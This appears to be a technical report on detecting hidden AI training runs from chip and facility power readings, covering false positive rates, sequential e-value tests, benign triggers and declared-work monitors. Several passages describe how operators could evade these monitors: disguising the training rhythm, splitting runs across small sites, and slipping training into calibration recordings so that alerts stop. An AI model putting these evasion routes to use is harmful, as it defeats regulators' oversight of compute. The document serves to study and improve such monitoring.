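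The 3.06% doesn't show what share of innocent runs would trigger an alert at some point. If non-training runs made up the same share of windows as of runs, there were about 10,000 innocent windows, and 310 of them were false positives. Those 310 could be all the windows from 16 runs, in which case 3% of innocent runs would trigger an alert, or single windows from 310 different runs, in which case more than half would.

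Some evidence supports the first possibility. Accuracy was 98.15% with five-second windows and stayed between 98.2% and 99.0% for all lengths from 15 seconds to two minutes. Longer windows would have averaged out most of the errors if they were temporary noise, so this suggests that much of the error comes from workloads that resemble the wrong class from beginning to end. A reviewer would need some other kind of evidence for these workloads, because watching them for longer would not help.

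Kimpson's recordings point the other way, at least for the check against declared work. Across five innocent runs of text generation, the check flagged only 5 of 850 windows (0.6%), but these were the first windows of each run, so every run contained a false positive. None would have raised an alarm, because Kimpson's monitor requires three flagged windows out of five, but a provider that acted on single windows would have had an alert every time a job started. A data centre with many short jobs would have a higher false positive rate per window than one with a few long jobs.

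The published rate is less certain when counted by run instead of by window. A rate of 3.06% measured on 10,000 independent windows would be accurate to within about a third of a percentage point. If 16 of 537 runs were misclassified, the true rate could be between 1.8% and 4.8%.

Even counting runs may overstate the sample size. The 537 innocent runs came from fewer than 60 different programs, which Rahman and Tajdari repeated on different chips. Repetition shows how consistently the detector handles a familiar program, but gives much less information about how it would handle a new one. For that question, the sample size is the number of programs. With 60 programs and no errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5% on the false-alarm rate.

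A better test would need little computing time. At five minutes a run, 15,000 innocent runs would take 1,250 chip-hours, or about half a day on a cluster of 100 chips. The hard part would be finding 15,000 workloads that differ from one another as those of a large provider's customers do.

### False positive rates published since April 2026

As recently as April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 proposed ways of monitoring and controlling AI chips and found no published study that measured false positives for detecting training from power. Ansari called measuring them a necessary step before regulators could base decisions on power readings, and pointed out that climate simulation and financial modelling also draw a lot of power for long periods. The review also cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model,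 using data from clusters whose users were not trying to hide anything. The false positive rate cannot be worked out from that figure or from Gargiulo and Kulp's 97%.

Four studies have appeared since then:

| Study | What it measures | Innocent samples | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine chip counters, including power | 537 runs of fewer than 60 programs | 3.06% of 30-second windows |
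| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in one H200 | 420 recordings | No total; an extra rule adds 0.6 to 2.5 points |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole facility | Simulated | Set at 1% in advance |
| Kimpson, classifier | Current in one H200 | 2 runs of text generation | 1.5% of 5-second windows |
| Kimpson, check against declared work | Current in one H200 | The same 2 runs | 0.6% of 5-second windows |

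The gap that Ansari described is smaller now, but the new figures are based on very little innocent work. Kimpson's two runs contain 340 windows, so 1.5% is five windows and 0.6% is two. All the windows show one small model generating text on one chip. Kimpson also trained the classifier on recordings from the same chip, including recordings of the same declared work, and describes this as the most favourable case for such a detector. For facility power, Kimpson and colleagues chose the 1% figure themselves by setting their threshold so that 1% of simulated innocent recordings would exceed it. They point out that the rate will hold in a real data centre only if the centre resembles their model.

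The table does not rank the detectors, because the studies tested them under different conditions. Kimpson's five-second windows give a detector less data than Rahman and Tajdari's 30-second windows. They also give it three times as many chances to be wrong in the same period, because a new window starts every five seconds instead of every 15. The innocent work also differed in every study.

### Detectors of covert mining

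Unauthorized cryptocurrency mining is a useful comparison because it is also heavy computing that the people running it want to disguise, and security researchers have been looking for it for longer than anyone has looked for hidden training.

*Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024) describes a prototype that senses the magnetic field around a graphics chip, which is strong during mining because the chip draws so much current. In tests on 14 chip models, it detected more than 98% of mining, with a false positive rate below 0.7%. Its likelihood ratio is therefore at least 140, more than four times that of Rahman and Tajdari's detector. But if 1 job in 1,000 were covert mining, a ratio of 140 would mean that only about 12% of alerts were correct.

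The same paper covers a second detector, which reached a detection rate of 99.86% using fan speed, temperature, power and the load on the processor and memory. These are similar to the counters that Rahman and Tajdari used. The paper also explains that such readings may not carry over from one machine to another, because a chip's temperature depends on the room, the model of chip, how it is installed and the thermal paste between the chip and its cooler. A large provider would see much more of this variation than a laboratory with a few machines.

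*SoK* (2021), a survey of cryptocurrency-mining malware, found reported detection close to 100% for every classifier it compared. However, *Detecting and forecasting cryptojacking attack trends in Internet of Things* reports that machine-learning detectors often have high false positive rates, especially on systems with heavy legitimate workloads. Both can be true because mining is easy to recognise on a mostly idle office computer, where hardly anything else keeps the processor fully busy for hours. In an AI data centre, nearly every paying customer's work does this, so a detector of hidden training would probably be less accurate there than the mining results suggest.

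### A real provider's customers

Nobody has published a false positive rate for the mix of customers in a commercial cloud. Rahman and Tajdari say their corpus lacks inference servers that handle many users at once, data-processing pipelines and predictive analytics, all of which are ordinary workloads for a cloud provider. They also never used more than eight chips at a time, and they used only Nvidia chips, so they have no results for chips from Google, Amazon or Huawei.

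Some of the missing workloads are likely to be hard to tell apart from training. Kimpson and colleagues warn that a group of servers that only read prompts may run in a regular cycle like that of training. So may inference in large batches, for example when a developer runs a model on thousands of test questions overnight. In their measurements on an Nvidia A100, the chip's power management also produced a slow rhythm whenever the load varied. These are reasons to expect false alerts, but how many is unknown.

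The mix matters because an overall false positive rate is an average over very different workloads. If 95% of a provider's innocent workloads have a false positive rate of 0.5% and the other 5%, all batch inference, have a rate of 50%, the overall rate is about 3%, much like Rahman and Tajdari's. Batch inference then causes five out of every six false alerts, so most of them would fall repeatedly on the same few customers. If batch inference doubles to 10% of the workloads, the overall rate rises to 5.5% with no change in the detector. A test corpus has whatever mix the researchers chose, so its average could be too high or too low for any particular provider.

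Better data from real clusters would help. NLR's *Dataset of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* contains power measurements of training and inference jobs run across different numbers of machines on Kestrel, the laboratory's supercomputer. NLR made it for energy planning, but researchers could use it to check detectors on jobs larger than a single machine. They still would not learn from it what a cloud's customers do.

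A provider could estimate a detector's false positive rate by running it on its own fleet for a few months without acting on the alerts. It would not need to investigate each alert. Violations are rare, so nearly all alerts on workloads declared as inference would be false, and the share of those workloads that raised an alert would be a good estimate of the rate. The estimate would be slightly too high because it would include any real violations, so it would be a safe upper limit for planning. The provider should count each customer's repeated jobs together, for the same reason that windows from one run do not count separately. It would have to repeat the measurement when its customers changed or a new way of serving models came into use.

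## What a false positive rate is counted over

The 1% false positive rate that Kimpson and colleagues chose for their power detector applies to a single five-minute window. A day has 288 such windows, so a meter on one innocent data centre would raise 2.9 false alerts a day on average. If the windows were independent, the chance of at least one false alert in a day would be 1 − 0.99^288, or about 94%. A regulator with 500 of these meters would receive an average of 1,440 false alerts a day.

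The same detector therefore has a false positive rate of 1% per window and 94% per site per day. Anyone who takes "1%" to mean that one innocent site in a hundred raises an alert will badly underestimate the workload. To limit each site to one false alert a year, the rate per window would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000. By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate that low would take at least three years of independent innocent windows from one site.

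Intrusion detection researchers disagreed about whether to count false alarms per decision or per day. McHugh objected to counting per day because the result depends on the amount of traffic as well as on the detector. Changing the timestamps on recorded test data would change the score, and running the same detectors on a busier network might raise the daily count ten- to a hundredfold. In *An Overview of Issues in Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2003), Mell, Hu and colleagues preferred counting per unit of time, because an outsider often cannot tell how many decisions a commercial detector makes. Three of these researchers worked at the laboratory whose tests McHugh was criticising.

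For power meters, it hardly matters whether the false positive rate is counted per decision or per day, because they make a fixed 288 decisions a day. The choice matters more for a detector that decides once per job, because the number of jobs can double while the detector stays the same. The safest practice is to publish the rate per decision together with the number of decisions per day. In McHugh's example, there are a million decisions a day, up to five real intrusions and a limit of 100 alerts. The false positive rate can then be at most 0.0095%, and that maximum halves if traffic doubles.

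### Repeated testing

Statisticians have known since at least the 1940s that anyone who keeps testing until a result looks significant will eventually get one, even if there is nothing to find. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. A monitor that alerts at the first window above its threshold does much the same thing, because it tests 288 times a day and stops at the first positive result.

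It is better to combine the windows and make one decision about the whole run than to set a much higher threshold for each window. For a false positive rate of 0.1% per site per day, only about 1 innocent window in 288,000 could exceed that threshold. The detector would then ignore a site where hundreds of windows were each moderately suspicious, which is how disguised training might look.

### From window scores to one decision

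In a real training run, the rhythm the detector looks for drifts, for example when chips overheat or network links become congested. To follow the drift, Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a tracking method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. The method cuts each five-minute window into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly the power oscillates at each frequency. It then finds the path through the frames that stays on strong oscillations without large jumps in frequency. The window's score is the average strength along that path, minus a penalty for the jumps.

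At a false positive rate of 1% per window, the tracker detected at least 96% of undisguised training windows, even when the rhythm drifted widely. A simpler search for a fixed frequency detected 98% with no drift but only 23% with moderate drift. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold for these tests so that two of 200 innocent windows were flagged. With so few windows, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 3.6%, or ten false alerts a day.

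For decisions about whole runs, they used a larger set of 5,000 innocent windows and combined the scores in four steps:

1. Compare the window's score with the 5,000 innocent scores. Its p-value is roughly the share of innocent windows that scored at least as high. To avoid a p-value of zero, they add one to the count and divide by 5,001.
2. Convert the p-value, p, into an e-value, e = 1/(2√p). A p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, a p-value of 0.25 gives 1, and a p-value of 1 gives 0.5. A window that scores above all 5,000 innocent ones gets about 35.
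3. Multiply the e-values together as the windows come in.
4. Raise an alert when the product exceeds 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of a false alert. They chose α = 0.001, so the product must exceed 1,000.

If two windows both have the highest possible e-value, the product of their e-values is 1,250, so the fastest possible alert takes ten minutes. Weaker evidence takes longer to trigger an alert, and unsuspicious windows lower the product.

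*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains an e-value as a gambler's winnings in a game that is fair if nothing is going on. Here the gambler starts with $1 and stakes all the money on each window, betting that the site is not innocent. The e-value is the factor by which the bet multiplies the money. At an innocent site, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the e-value, 1/(2√p), averages exactly 1 and the gambler neither gains nor loses on average. This formula is the κ = 1/2 case of a family that Vovk and Wang give in *E-values* (2019), κp^(κ−1) for any κ between 0 and 1. The more obvious choice, 1/p, would not be a fair bet, because its average is infinite.

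The error guarantee holds however long anyone watches because the bets are fair. If a gambler at every innocent site starts with $1 and stops on reaching $1,000, fair bets keep the gamblers' average at $1, no matter how many windows have passed. If more than 1 gambler in 1,000 had reached $1,000, their money alone would bring the average above $1, which is impossible. So the chance that an innocent site ever reaches the alert level is at most 1 in 1,000. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives the general result, Ville's inequality, that the chance of ever reaching any level c is at most 1/c.

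For the guarantee to hold, *Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values* (2024) requires each p-value to be valid given everything observed before it. If a suspicious window at an innocent site makes the next window more likely to be suspicious, the gambler can profit from the pattern and the bets are no longer fair.

A verifier who commits to a fixed observation period can use an alert level below 1/α, according to *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026). Kimpson and colleagues also tried a fixed-time rule, which counts the flagged windows and raises an alert if an innocent site would be unlikely to have so many. It raised two false alerts in 2,000 innocent runs but caught fewer hidden runs than the running product.

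### Results after a day

The running product raised three false alerts in 2,000 innocent runs of 24 hours each. That is 0.15% per run, with a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.44%, which is consistent with the target of 0.1%. Alerting on single windows at the 1% threshold would have produced about 5,800 false alerts in the same runs.

For hidden training, Kimpson and colleagues tested the running product against the two disguises that had worked best against single windows. Both vary the amount of work between data exchanges, which blurs the rhythm. The first hid 55% of windows, but the running product caught 68% of the runs within an hour and all 200 within six hours. The second hid up to 73% of windows, and the running product caught 44% of those runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% after a day. In a small training experiment, this second disguise needed 93% more computing than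 honest training to reach the same result.

Waiting longer would hardly improve on 87%. For 25 of the 200 runs, the product does not grow on average, so we would not expect the test ever to catch them. With this formula, the product grows only if the geometric mean of the p-values is below 0.25, whereas at an innocent site it is about 0.37. A run between those values looks more suspicious than an innocent site, but its product still tends to shrink. A more cautious bet, with κ = 0.9, would eventually catch runs with a geometric mean below about 0.35, but it would be much slower to catch obvious training because its highest e-value is only about 2.

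All these results come from synthetic data. Kimpson and colleagues adapted a published model of training power that other researchers had built to study grid stability. They had no such model for inference, so they wrote one based on how serving software schedules requests, and they have not checked it against measured power. The three false alerts in 2,000 runs are therefore weak evidence about real sites, where a persistent background load could make false alerts cluster over weeks.

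### Training that starts later

In the simulations, the hidden training began at the same moment as the test. A real site might do honest work for months first, which would usually drive the running product close to zero. The product still averages 1 across many innocent sites, but a few sites with very high values by chance account for nearly all of that average. At a typical site, the product shrinks by about 18% per window and falls from 1 to about 10^−24 after a day. After 30 innocent days, even an unbroken series of the most suspicious windows possible would take about 39 hours to raise the product to 1,000, compared with ten minutes from a fresh start.

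*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) solves this by starting a new test at every observation and adding up the products of all the tests. The monitor raises an alert when the sum reaches a level A. The guarantee now limits how often false alerts occur. At an innocent site, the average time until a false alert is at least A windows, which is at least 1,000 days when A = 288,000. If training then began and every window had the highest possible e-value, the alert would come within 20 minutes, however long the site had been innocent.

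A regulator could require the stricter guarantee, a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alert at a site. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, compare the two guarantees. Under the stricter one, their bound on the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, and the monitor always has some chance of never detecting the change. For permanent monitoring, the frequency guarantee seems more useful, because a review team has to plan for a number of alerts per week.

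### Innocent workloads with a training-like rhythm

Combining windows reduces the effect of random errors, which average out over a day. It doesn't help with an innocent workload that always resembles training. The test measures how much a site differs from the 5,000 comparison windows, and a site with an unusual workload does differ from them. More windows strengthen the evidence of that difference, even though its cause is innocent.

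Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that train no model but have a rhythm similar to training. Two do most or all of the calculations of training without keeping the result. The others are a non-AI program with a regular cycle, inference requests arriving in regular bursts, and a chip's power controller. Three classifiers, each set to a 1% false positive rate on ordinary inference, flagged all five loads in at least 97% of recordings. If each flagged window had a p-value of 0.01 or less, its e-value would be at least 5, and five in a row would be enough for an alert. A site running one of these loads would then raise an alert within half an hour, and again after every restart.

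Better analysis of the same meter's readings cannot solve this completely, because two workloads that draw power in the same way produce the same readings. The power controller may matter less at large sites, however. Controllers on separate chips run out of step, so their combined power swings should grow only with the square root of the number of chips, while the swings from synchronised training grow in proportion to the number of chips. Across 10,000 chips, the controllers' swings would be 100 times those of a single chip and the training swings 10,000 times, although nobody has confirmed this with a meter at a real facility.

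Suppose a detector flags 1% of all innocent windows across 500 sites. If the errors are random, about 470 sites have at least one flagged window on any day, and the combined test removes nearly all of these alerts. If the errors come from five sites whose activity looks like training in every window, the combined test flags the same five sites every day. Someone then has to use other kinds of evidence to find out what those sites are running.

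Once a reviewer has explained an alert, the monitor could use that explanation to assess later ones. Researchers who search for gravitational waves keep a catalogue of rhythms their own instruments produce and discard any signal that matches an entry. Kimpson and colleagues suggest a similar list for each data centre, but an operator who knew the list could adjust a hidden training run to match an entry. A verifier could also compare each site with its own past recordings, if somebody can be sure the site was not training when those recordings were made.

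### A few hundred facilities or 100,000 chips

Only a few providers have facilities that can host frontier training, so a regulator could watch a few hundred facilities instead of millions of workloads. This addresses much of the base-rate problem. If the regulator watches 500 facilities and restarts the combined test every day with a false positive rate of 0.1%, it will receive one false alert every two days. The interval around the simulated result is 0.05% to 0.44%, which means between one false alert every four days and about two a day, few enough for a small team to investigate them all.

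Most of these alerts would still be false. If one of the 500 facilities hid training on a single day, the regulator would have about 180 false alerts that year and at most one correct one. But a frontier run lasts for weeks or months, so a facility that the test can catch would probably raise alerts on many days. If random false alerts are independent from day to day, an innocent facility has a one-in-a-million chance of raising them on two given consecutive days. Across 500 facilities, that would happen about once in five and a half years. Nearly every facility with repeated alerts would therefore be either a violator or an innocent look-alike.

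Look-alikes seriously weaken this reply. If ten of the 500 facilities ran innocent work with a training-like rhythm, they would produce ten alerts a day, 20 times as many as random error would. But the small number of facilities helps here too, because inspectors can get to know ten unusual sites but could never get to know 30,000 unusual workloads.

A developer could also avoid the large facilities by splitting a run over many smaller ones. Rahman and Tajdari cite an argument by Seferis and Fist that such splitting is detectable, but only if somebody classifies the workload at each host. The regulator would then also have to watch smaller sites, and the same test would raise 50 false alerts a day if there were 50,000 such sites. When many customers share a facility, an alert from its power meter does not identify which one is responsible. The method also needs the hidden run to be a large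 part of the load. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, detection still worked when training accounted for only 20% of the facility's peak computing power, but they did not test smaller shares.

Monitoring each chip separately would make it easier to identify the customer but would require far more decisions. Kimpson's monitor for a single chip raised one false alert in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 273,000 false alerts a day, compared with one every two days from the 500 facilities.

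The figure of 273,000 comes from a single alert in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip, which was idle for all but half an hour of that time. With only one event, the 95% interval for the daily total runs from about 7,000 to 1.5 million. The figure also depends on the assumption that a provider would review every chip's alerts separately, which would make little sense because a frontier run should trigger alerts on thousands of chips together. A provider could therefore ignore an alert that came from only one chip.

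Requiring many chips to agree would remove most random errors, but it would not help when the chips all trigger alerts for the same innocent reason. In Kimpson's recordings, the first window of every text-generation run looked suspicious. A customer who started a text-generation job on 1,000 chips could produce 1,000 suspicious windows at once, and the provider should count them as a single alert about that job.

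## Detector errors, permitted activity and failed attempts

A provider can group suspicious readings from 1,000 chips into a single alert, but a reviewer still has to find out what caused it. So far, this report has counted any alert about an innocent unit as a false positive. That definition is enough to predict how many alerts a team will receive, but to reduce the number, the team has to know what causes them. Many of the causes have nothing to do with the detector's accuracy.

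Suppose a provider looks for hidden training and receives three alerts. The first comes from a customer whose chips were processing long prompts, which the detector mistook for training. This is a detector error, and a better classifier might prevent it. The second comes from a customer who was training a model and was entitled to. Security staff call this a benign trigger, because the alert correctly matched its rule but the activity was legitimate. The third comes from a thief who tried to start a job from a stolen account but failed the login check. This is a failed attempt, which did no damage but was still malicious.

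Raising the alert threshold helps with many detector errors, because misread work often scores lower than real training. It doesn't help with alerts about permitted activity, because a threshold high enough to exclude lawful training would exclude unlawful training too. For those alerts, reviewers need to know what the customer has declared or is licensed to do. After a failed attempt, the provider can block the source automatically and keep a record in case the source returns.

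It is not always easy to tell a detector error from a benign trigger. Microsoft's *View and Manage security alerts* defines a false positive as an alert about activity that did not happen. A "benign true positive" is an alert about real activity that was not malicious, such as a penetration test, in which a company pays outsiders to attack its own systems. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a case that could be classed as either. A security rule looked for the words "drop table", a command that attackers use to delete data, and one company sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, so every sale raised an alert. The words matched the rule, but nobody had attacked a database, so the alerts were false positives by Microsoft's definition. A practical test is whether a better reading of the same data would have prevented the alert, as it would have for the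 furniture sales but would not for lawful training.

### 115.6 million alerts at a supercomputing centre

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted the alerts in each of these categories at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The centre serves more than 17,000 researchers, and the nine members of its security operations centre (SOC) investigate security alerts. From 2018 to 2022 the supercomputing centre's network monitor raised 115.6 million alerts, between 24,000 and 134,000 a day depending on the period.

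Yang and colleagues sorted only the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 onwards, by which time the centre had begun to block some sources automatically. Successful attacks caused 1,114 alerts, or 0.01%. At least 27% came from failed attempts, mostly outsiders scanning the network for weak points, and 49% were benign triggers. Nobody could explain the remaining 24%. Any detector errors would be among these, but they did not count errors separately, so the study gives no error rate for the detector.

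The figure of 0.01% depends heavily on one incident. Only three known attacks in that period raised alerts, and one of them raised 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. Without that attack, about one alert in a million would have belonged to a successful attack. The intruder entered a database server through an account that had no password, and no alert came before or during the break-in. The alerts began when the intruder used the server to scan and attack other machines, and an analyst cut the server off about three and a half hours later. An intruder who hadn't scanned or attacked other machines might have stayed much longer.

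The same intruder had scanned the centre's network on five days about a month earlier, and each scan had raised an alert. Failed attempts can therefore give early warning. But these five alerts were hard to pick out among millions of others from about 721,000 attacking addresses. Three-quarters of those addresses were active for only one day.

Outside security firms testing the network at the centre's request produced about 2.7 million of the benign triggers, most of them while checking for a single newly discovered software flaw. Another 2.6 million were notices that the monitor had failed to write its logs, which are unrelated to attacks. Leaving those out would lower benign triggers from 49% to about 31% of all alerts. The centre also hosted websites for partner organisations, and these sites triggered alerts because outside names on inside machines looked like a sign of intrusion.

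Identifying the benign triggers took a lot of manual work because the centre had documented little of its own activity. Yang and colleagues worked with two of the centre's analysts to compile lists of approved machines and ask users and administrators about others. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the automatic blocking and had not recorded anywhere.

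Automatic blocking handled 44.9% of the alerts, leaving almost 14,000 a day. The centre had designed it to act only on patterns it was very sure of, but benign triggers accounted for 17.5 of those 44.9 percentage points, or about 39% of everything the system blocked. Blocking a scanner by mistake does little harm because it can try again later, but a similar error in compute monitoring could stop a paying customer's job.

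The network alerts also missed 4 of 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. The owners of the affected accounts reported two of them, and other people or tools uncovered the other two. In one of the four, somebody stole computing power by taking over a user's account and mining cryptocurrency on the centre's servers. The SOC then wrote a rule for mining, which later detected an insider mining Bitcoin there. The rule raised one alert on a day with 24,921 in total.

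These findings come from one unusual site, a research centre that has to accept connections from all over the world, whereas most companies can refuse them. The data cover only network alerts, and the 11 attacks are only the ones somebody eventually noticed. The exact percentages will not apply to a commercial cloud, but the difficulty of explaining permitted activity probably will, since a cloud provider knows even less about what its customers are doing.

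### Why analysts blame benign triggers

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often produced false positives, yet they were evenly divided on whether intrusion detectors were inadequate. In the interviews, analysts used "false positive" for almost any alert that needed no action, and they attributed most of these to activity the organisation had good reason to allow. This explains how some practitioners could report frequent false positives without considering the detectors inadequate. The "99%" in the paper's title is one analyst's impression of the alerts at one SOC. Survey respondents' estimates varied widely. One said that 1 alert in 100 was a real threat, and another said that 50 in 200 were.

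A common example was outdated Java software. The rule correctly reported a version with known weaknesses, but the alerts never stopped because many companies kept that version for older systems that depended on it. Other alerts came from unannounced changes. One SOC investigated a surge of unusual network traffic before learning that a new security tool had caused it. The networking team, which sat next to the SOC, had not known about the tool either. Another team investigated heavy traffic between two companies until someone discovered that one had just bought the other.

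Benign triggers are common elsewhere too. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas, Kalajdjieski and colleagues, 2024) examines security incidents that analysts at many companies had graded.

| | Yang and colleagues | Freitas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they counted | All network alerts | Graded incidents |
| Real attack or threat | 0.01% | 19% |
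| Failed attempt | 27% | Not separate |
| Permitted activity | 49% | 46% |
| Detector error | Not separate | 35% |
| Unexplained | 24% | – |

The columns are not directly comparable, partly because Freitas and colleagues capped the number of similar incidents in their data, which reduces the weight of the most repetitive alerts. Permitted activity made up nearly half of the cases in both studies, but detector errors made up at most 24% of the alerts at the supercomputing centre and 35% of the graded incidents. A provider should therefore measure its own mix before deciding whether to improve the detector or collect more information about customers.

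That requires reviewers to agree on what counts as benign, which is difficult. Freitas and colleagues trained a model to grade incidents as real, benign or false. In one region, 81% of its mistakes involved the benign category, which they attribute mainly to the lack of a standard definition. The model dismissed 220 of 1,149 real attacks, or 19%, and labelled 170 of those benign. They describe this mistake, the most serious kind, as rare, at 2.4% of all incidents. It is tempting to label anything that looks familiar "benign", so a reviewer should have to record which permission or explanation justified the label.

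From their interviews, Alahmadi and colleagues derived five properties of a useful alert:

- **Reliable:** the rule looks for a specific activity and uses features that do not change from week to week. Its designers count detector errors and benign triggers separately.
- **Explainable:** the analyst can see why the alert fired.
- **Analytical:** the analyst can question the data and test ideas about what happened.
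- **Contextual:** the alert comes with facts about the organisation, such as its working hours. One analyst had investigated missing traffic on a Friday before realising that the customer's offices were closed that day.
- **Transferable:** staff can adapt the detector to the site where they use it.

A compute alert that gives only a 93% probability of training would lack most of these properties. A better one would show the pattern in the power readings, the number of chips, the customer's declaration and the total computing time billed. Alahmadi and colleagues based these recommendations on complaints from a small group, mostly in Britain and the security industry, and did not test whether alerts designed this way lead to better decisions.

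### Exceptions that outlive their purpose

The usual response to a benign trigger is to write an exception. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) discusses a rule that detected malware by the name a program sends when it contacts a website. Some harmless software used the same name, so every request it made raised an alert. The paper suggests matching something closer to the malicious action, though this would miss some variants. Alternatively, the rule could exempt the harmless software or limit each machine to one alert in a given period.

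Amazon Web Services (AWS) already allows exceptions to one kind of compute alert, which its GuardDuty service raises when it detects cryptocurrency mining on rented machines. AWS's *GuardDuty Runtime Monitoring finding types* advises customers who mine on purpose to write a suppression rule, which hides further alerts of that kind. If the customer did not expect the activity, AWS recommends assuming that an intruder has taken over the machine. The customer can safely write the exception because the customer would be the victim of any theft, but in a search for hidden training the customer is the suspect, so somebody else must approve it.

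Exceptions also tend to outlast the reasons for them. Dhananjeyan and U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, traced nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of security rules. Contributors added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them only 304 times. Dhananjeyan and U estimate that 87% of exceptions were still in force after three years. Contributors were no quicker to withdraw an exception when the rule was the only one covering a type of attack. Adding an exception stops an immediate nuisance, but removing one is nobody's job and requires finding out why it was added.

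Many of these exceptions would be easy to abuse. Of those that depended on a file's name or location, 64% would accept any program whose file had the right name, and an attacker can choose that name. Another 33% required the file to be in a protected location, which is much harder to arrange. Similarly, in compute monitoring, an exception for every job labelled "batch inference" would be worthless, because the customer writes the label. An exception for customers whose bills show too few chip-hours for a reportable run is much safer, because the provider produces the bill. Either kind should have an expiry date.

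### Declared work as the list of exceptions

A declaration works like an exception that the customer requests in advance. In the earlier example, a perfect training detector raised 200 alerts among 1,000 customers, and 180 of these concerned lawful training. If 95% of the lawful trainers had declared their runs and the provider had checked the declarations, only 9 innocent alerts would remain alongside the 20 alerts about violators. Precision would rise from 10% to 69% without any change to the detector. This assumes that the provider's checks prevent violators from getting false declarations accepted.

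Kimpson's monitor, the November 2026 check of a chip's current against its declared work, takes this idea further. The verifier records the chip doing each kind of declared work and, using no examples of training, fits a model that scores how much each new five-second window differs from those recordings. Kimpson used a separate set of recordings to set the threshold, so that 5% of the declared windows in that set exceeded it.

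Kimpson tested the monitor on 188 episodes, each lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, in which the chip switched between declared text generation and hidden training. The monitor caught all of them, typically within 3 seconds of the first training step, but that count includes 47 episodes that began while an alert was already active. None of the disguises had been designed to defeat this monitor.

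The monitor was also in alert 99.8% of the time during 57 minutes of harmless computing unrelated to AI. A classifier that had learned to recognise training raised no alert on the same work. Both results were correct, because the monitor was built to detect undeclared work and the classifier to detect training, and this work was undeclared but was not training. The alert would be correct under a treaty that required operators to declare everything, but it would be a benign trigger in an ordinary cloud, where customers may run any lawful program without telling anyone. This kind of monitor therefore suits a facility with a short, stable list of permitted jobs much better than a public cloud.

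Even a perfect monitor would raise innocent alerts when customers made mistakes in their declarations. Suppose 1% of a million workloads have a late or incorrect declaration and 1 in 1,000 hides training. The monitor would correctly flag about 10,000 undeclared but innocent workloads and 1,000 violations, so only about 9% of its alerts would concern hidden training. A simpler declaration form or an automatic reminder might raise that percentage, but better sensors could not.

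### A flood of alerts or none at all

When declared work is missing from the recordings, the effect depends on which recordings lack it. When Kimpson recorded only text generation, the monitor was in alert for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle. In another test he left prompt reading out of the recordings, and the monitor flagged every window of it. So many alerts are a nuisance, but the verifier will almost certainly notice them and soon find out what is missing.

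A badly set threshold is more dangerous because it can stop the monitor from raising alerts. Kimpson again fitted the model to text generation alone, but this time he included idle time in the recordings used to set the threshold. The model had not been fitted to idle chips, so the idle windows got very high scores. The threshold had to rise from 0.569 to 0.786 to keep 95% of the declared windows below it. At the lower value, the monitor had flagged every window in which training and inference shared the chip. At the higher value, it flagged none of these windows and missed all 188 hidden episodes. It also raised no alerts on declared text generation, so a verifier who saw only the lack of alerts would have thought the monitor was working well.

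A provider could easily make this mistake in good faith. If it received thousands of alerts about idle chips, the quickest way to stop them would be to raise the threshold, but that might also stop the alerts about training. It is safer to add recordings of the missing work to the model.

An operator could also cause the silence on purpose by training while the verifier makes the recordings. When 18 windows (90 seconds) of training were added to the 340 honest windows that set the threshold, the monitor completely missed the most difficult of Kimpson's hidden runs. A planted test with ordinary training would not have exposed this, because the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training. Kimpson therefore wants inspectors to witness the recordings and ensure that no training takes place. The recordings should also span several days, since in a rough check a monitor calibrated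 on one day's recording flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate that the hidden computing a power meter cannot rule out falls from 116% of a machine's declared capacity to 5.9% if inspectors can re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions.

### Unregistered customers, abandoned runs and late declarations

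Suppose a small company rents 64 H100s for a month and trains a model without registering with anyone, and a training detector raises an alert. Even at peak speed, the chips could perform only about 1.7 × 10^23 operations in that month, around 1/600 of a 10^26 threshold. If the law requires only larger developers to register, this is a benign trigger, and the provider could close such alerts automatically from the billing record. If the law requires every customer who trains a model to register, the same alert is a correct detection of a minor violation. The provider therefore has to write down which rule an alert is meant to enforce before anyone can judge whether the alert was correct.

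An abandoned run is harder to classify than a blocked login, which leaves a thief with nothing, because the developer may keep a partly trained model and finish it elsewhere. Suppose a developer secretly starts a 90-day run that would reach 10^26 operations and stops after nine days, at about 10^25. This looks like a failed attempt if the law covers only runs that pass the threshold. If the law requires notice before a run starts, the developer broke it on the first day. The provider should keep a record of the nine days so that a regulator can add them to any later run.

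The detector also cannot show why a run stopped, which matters because the developer may have run out of money, had a hardware fault or heard about the investigation. The run may not have produced a model either. Kimpson included runs that did all the calculations of training but discarded every update, and the monitor flagged every window of those runs. He compares an alert to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which requires inspectors to investigate but does not establish that anyone broke the agreement.

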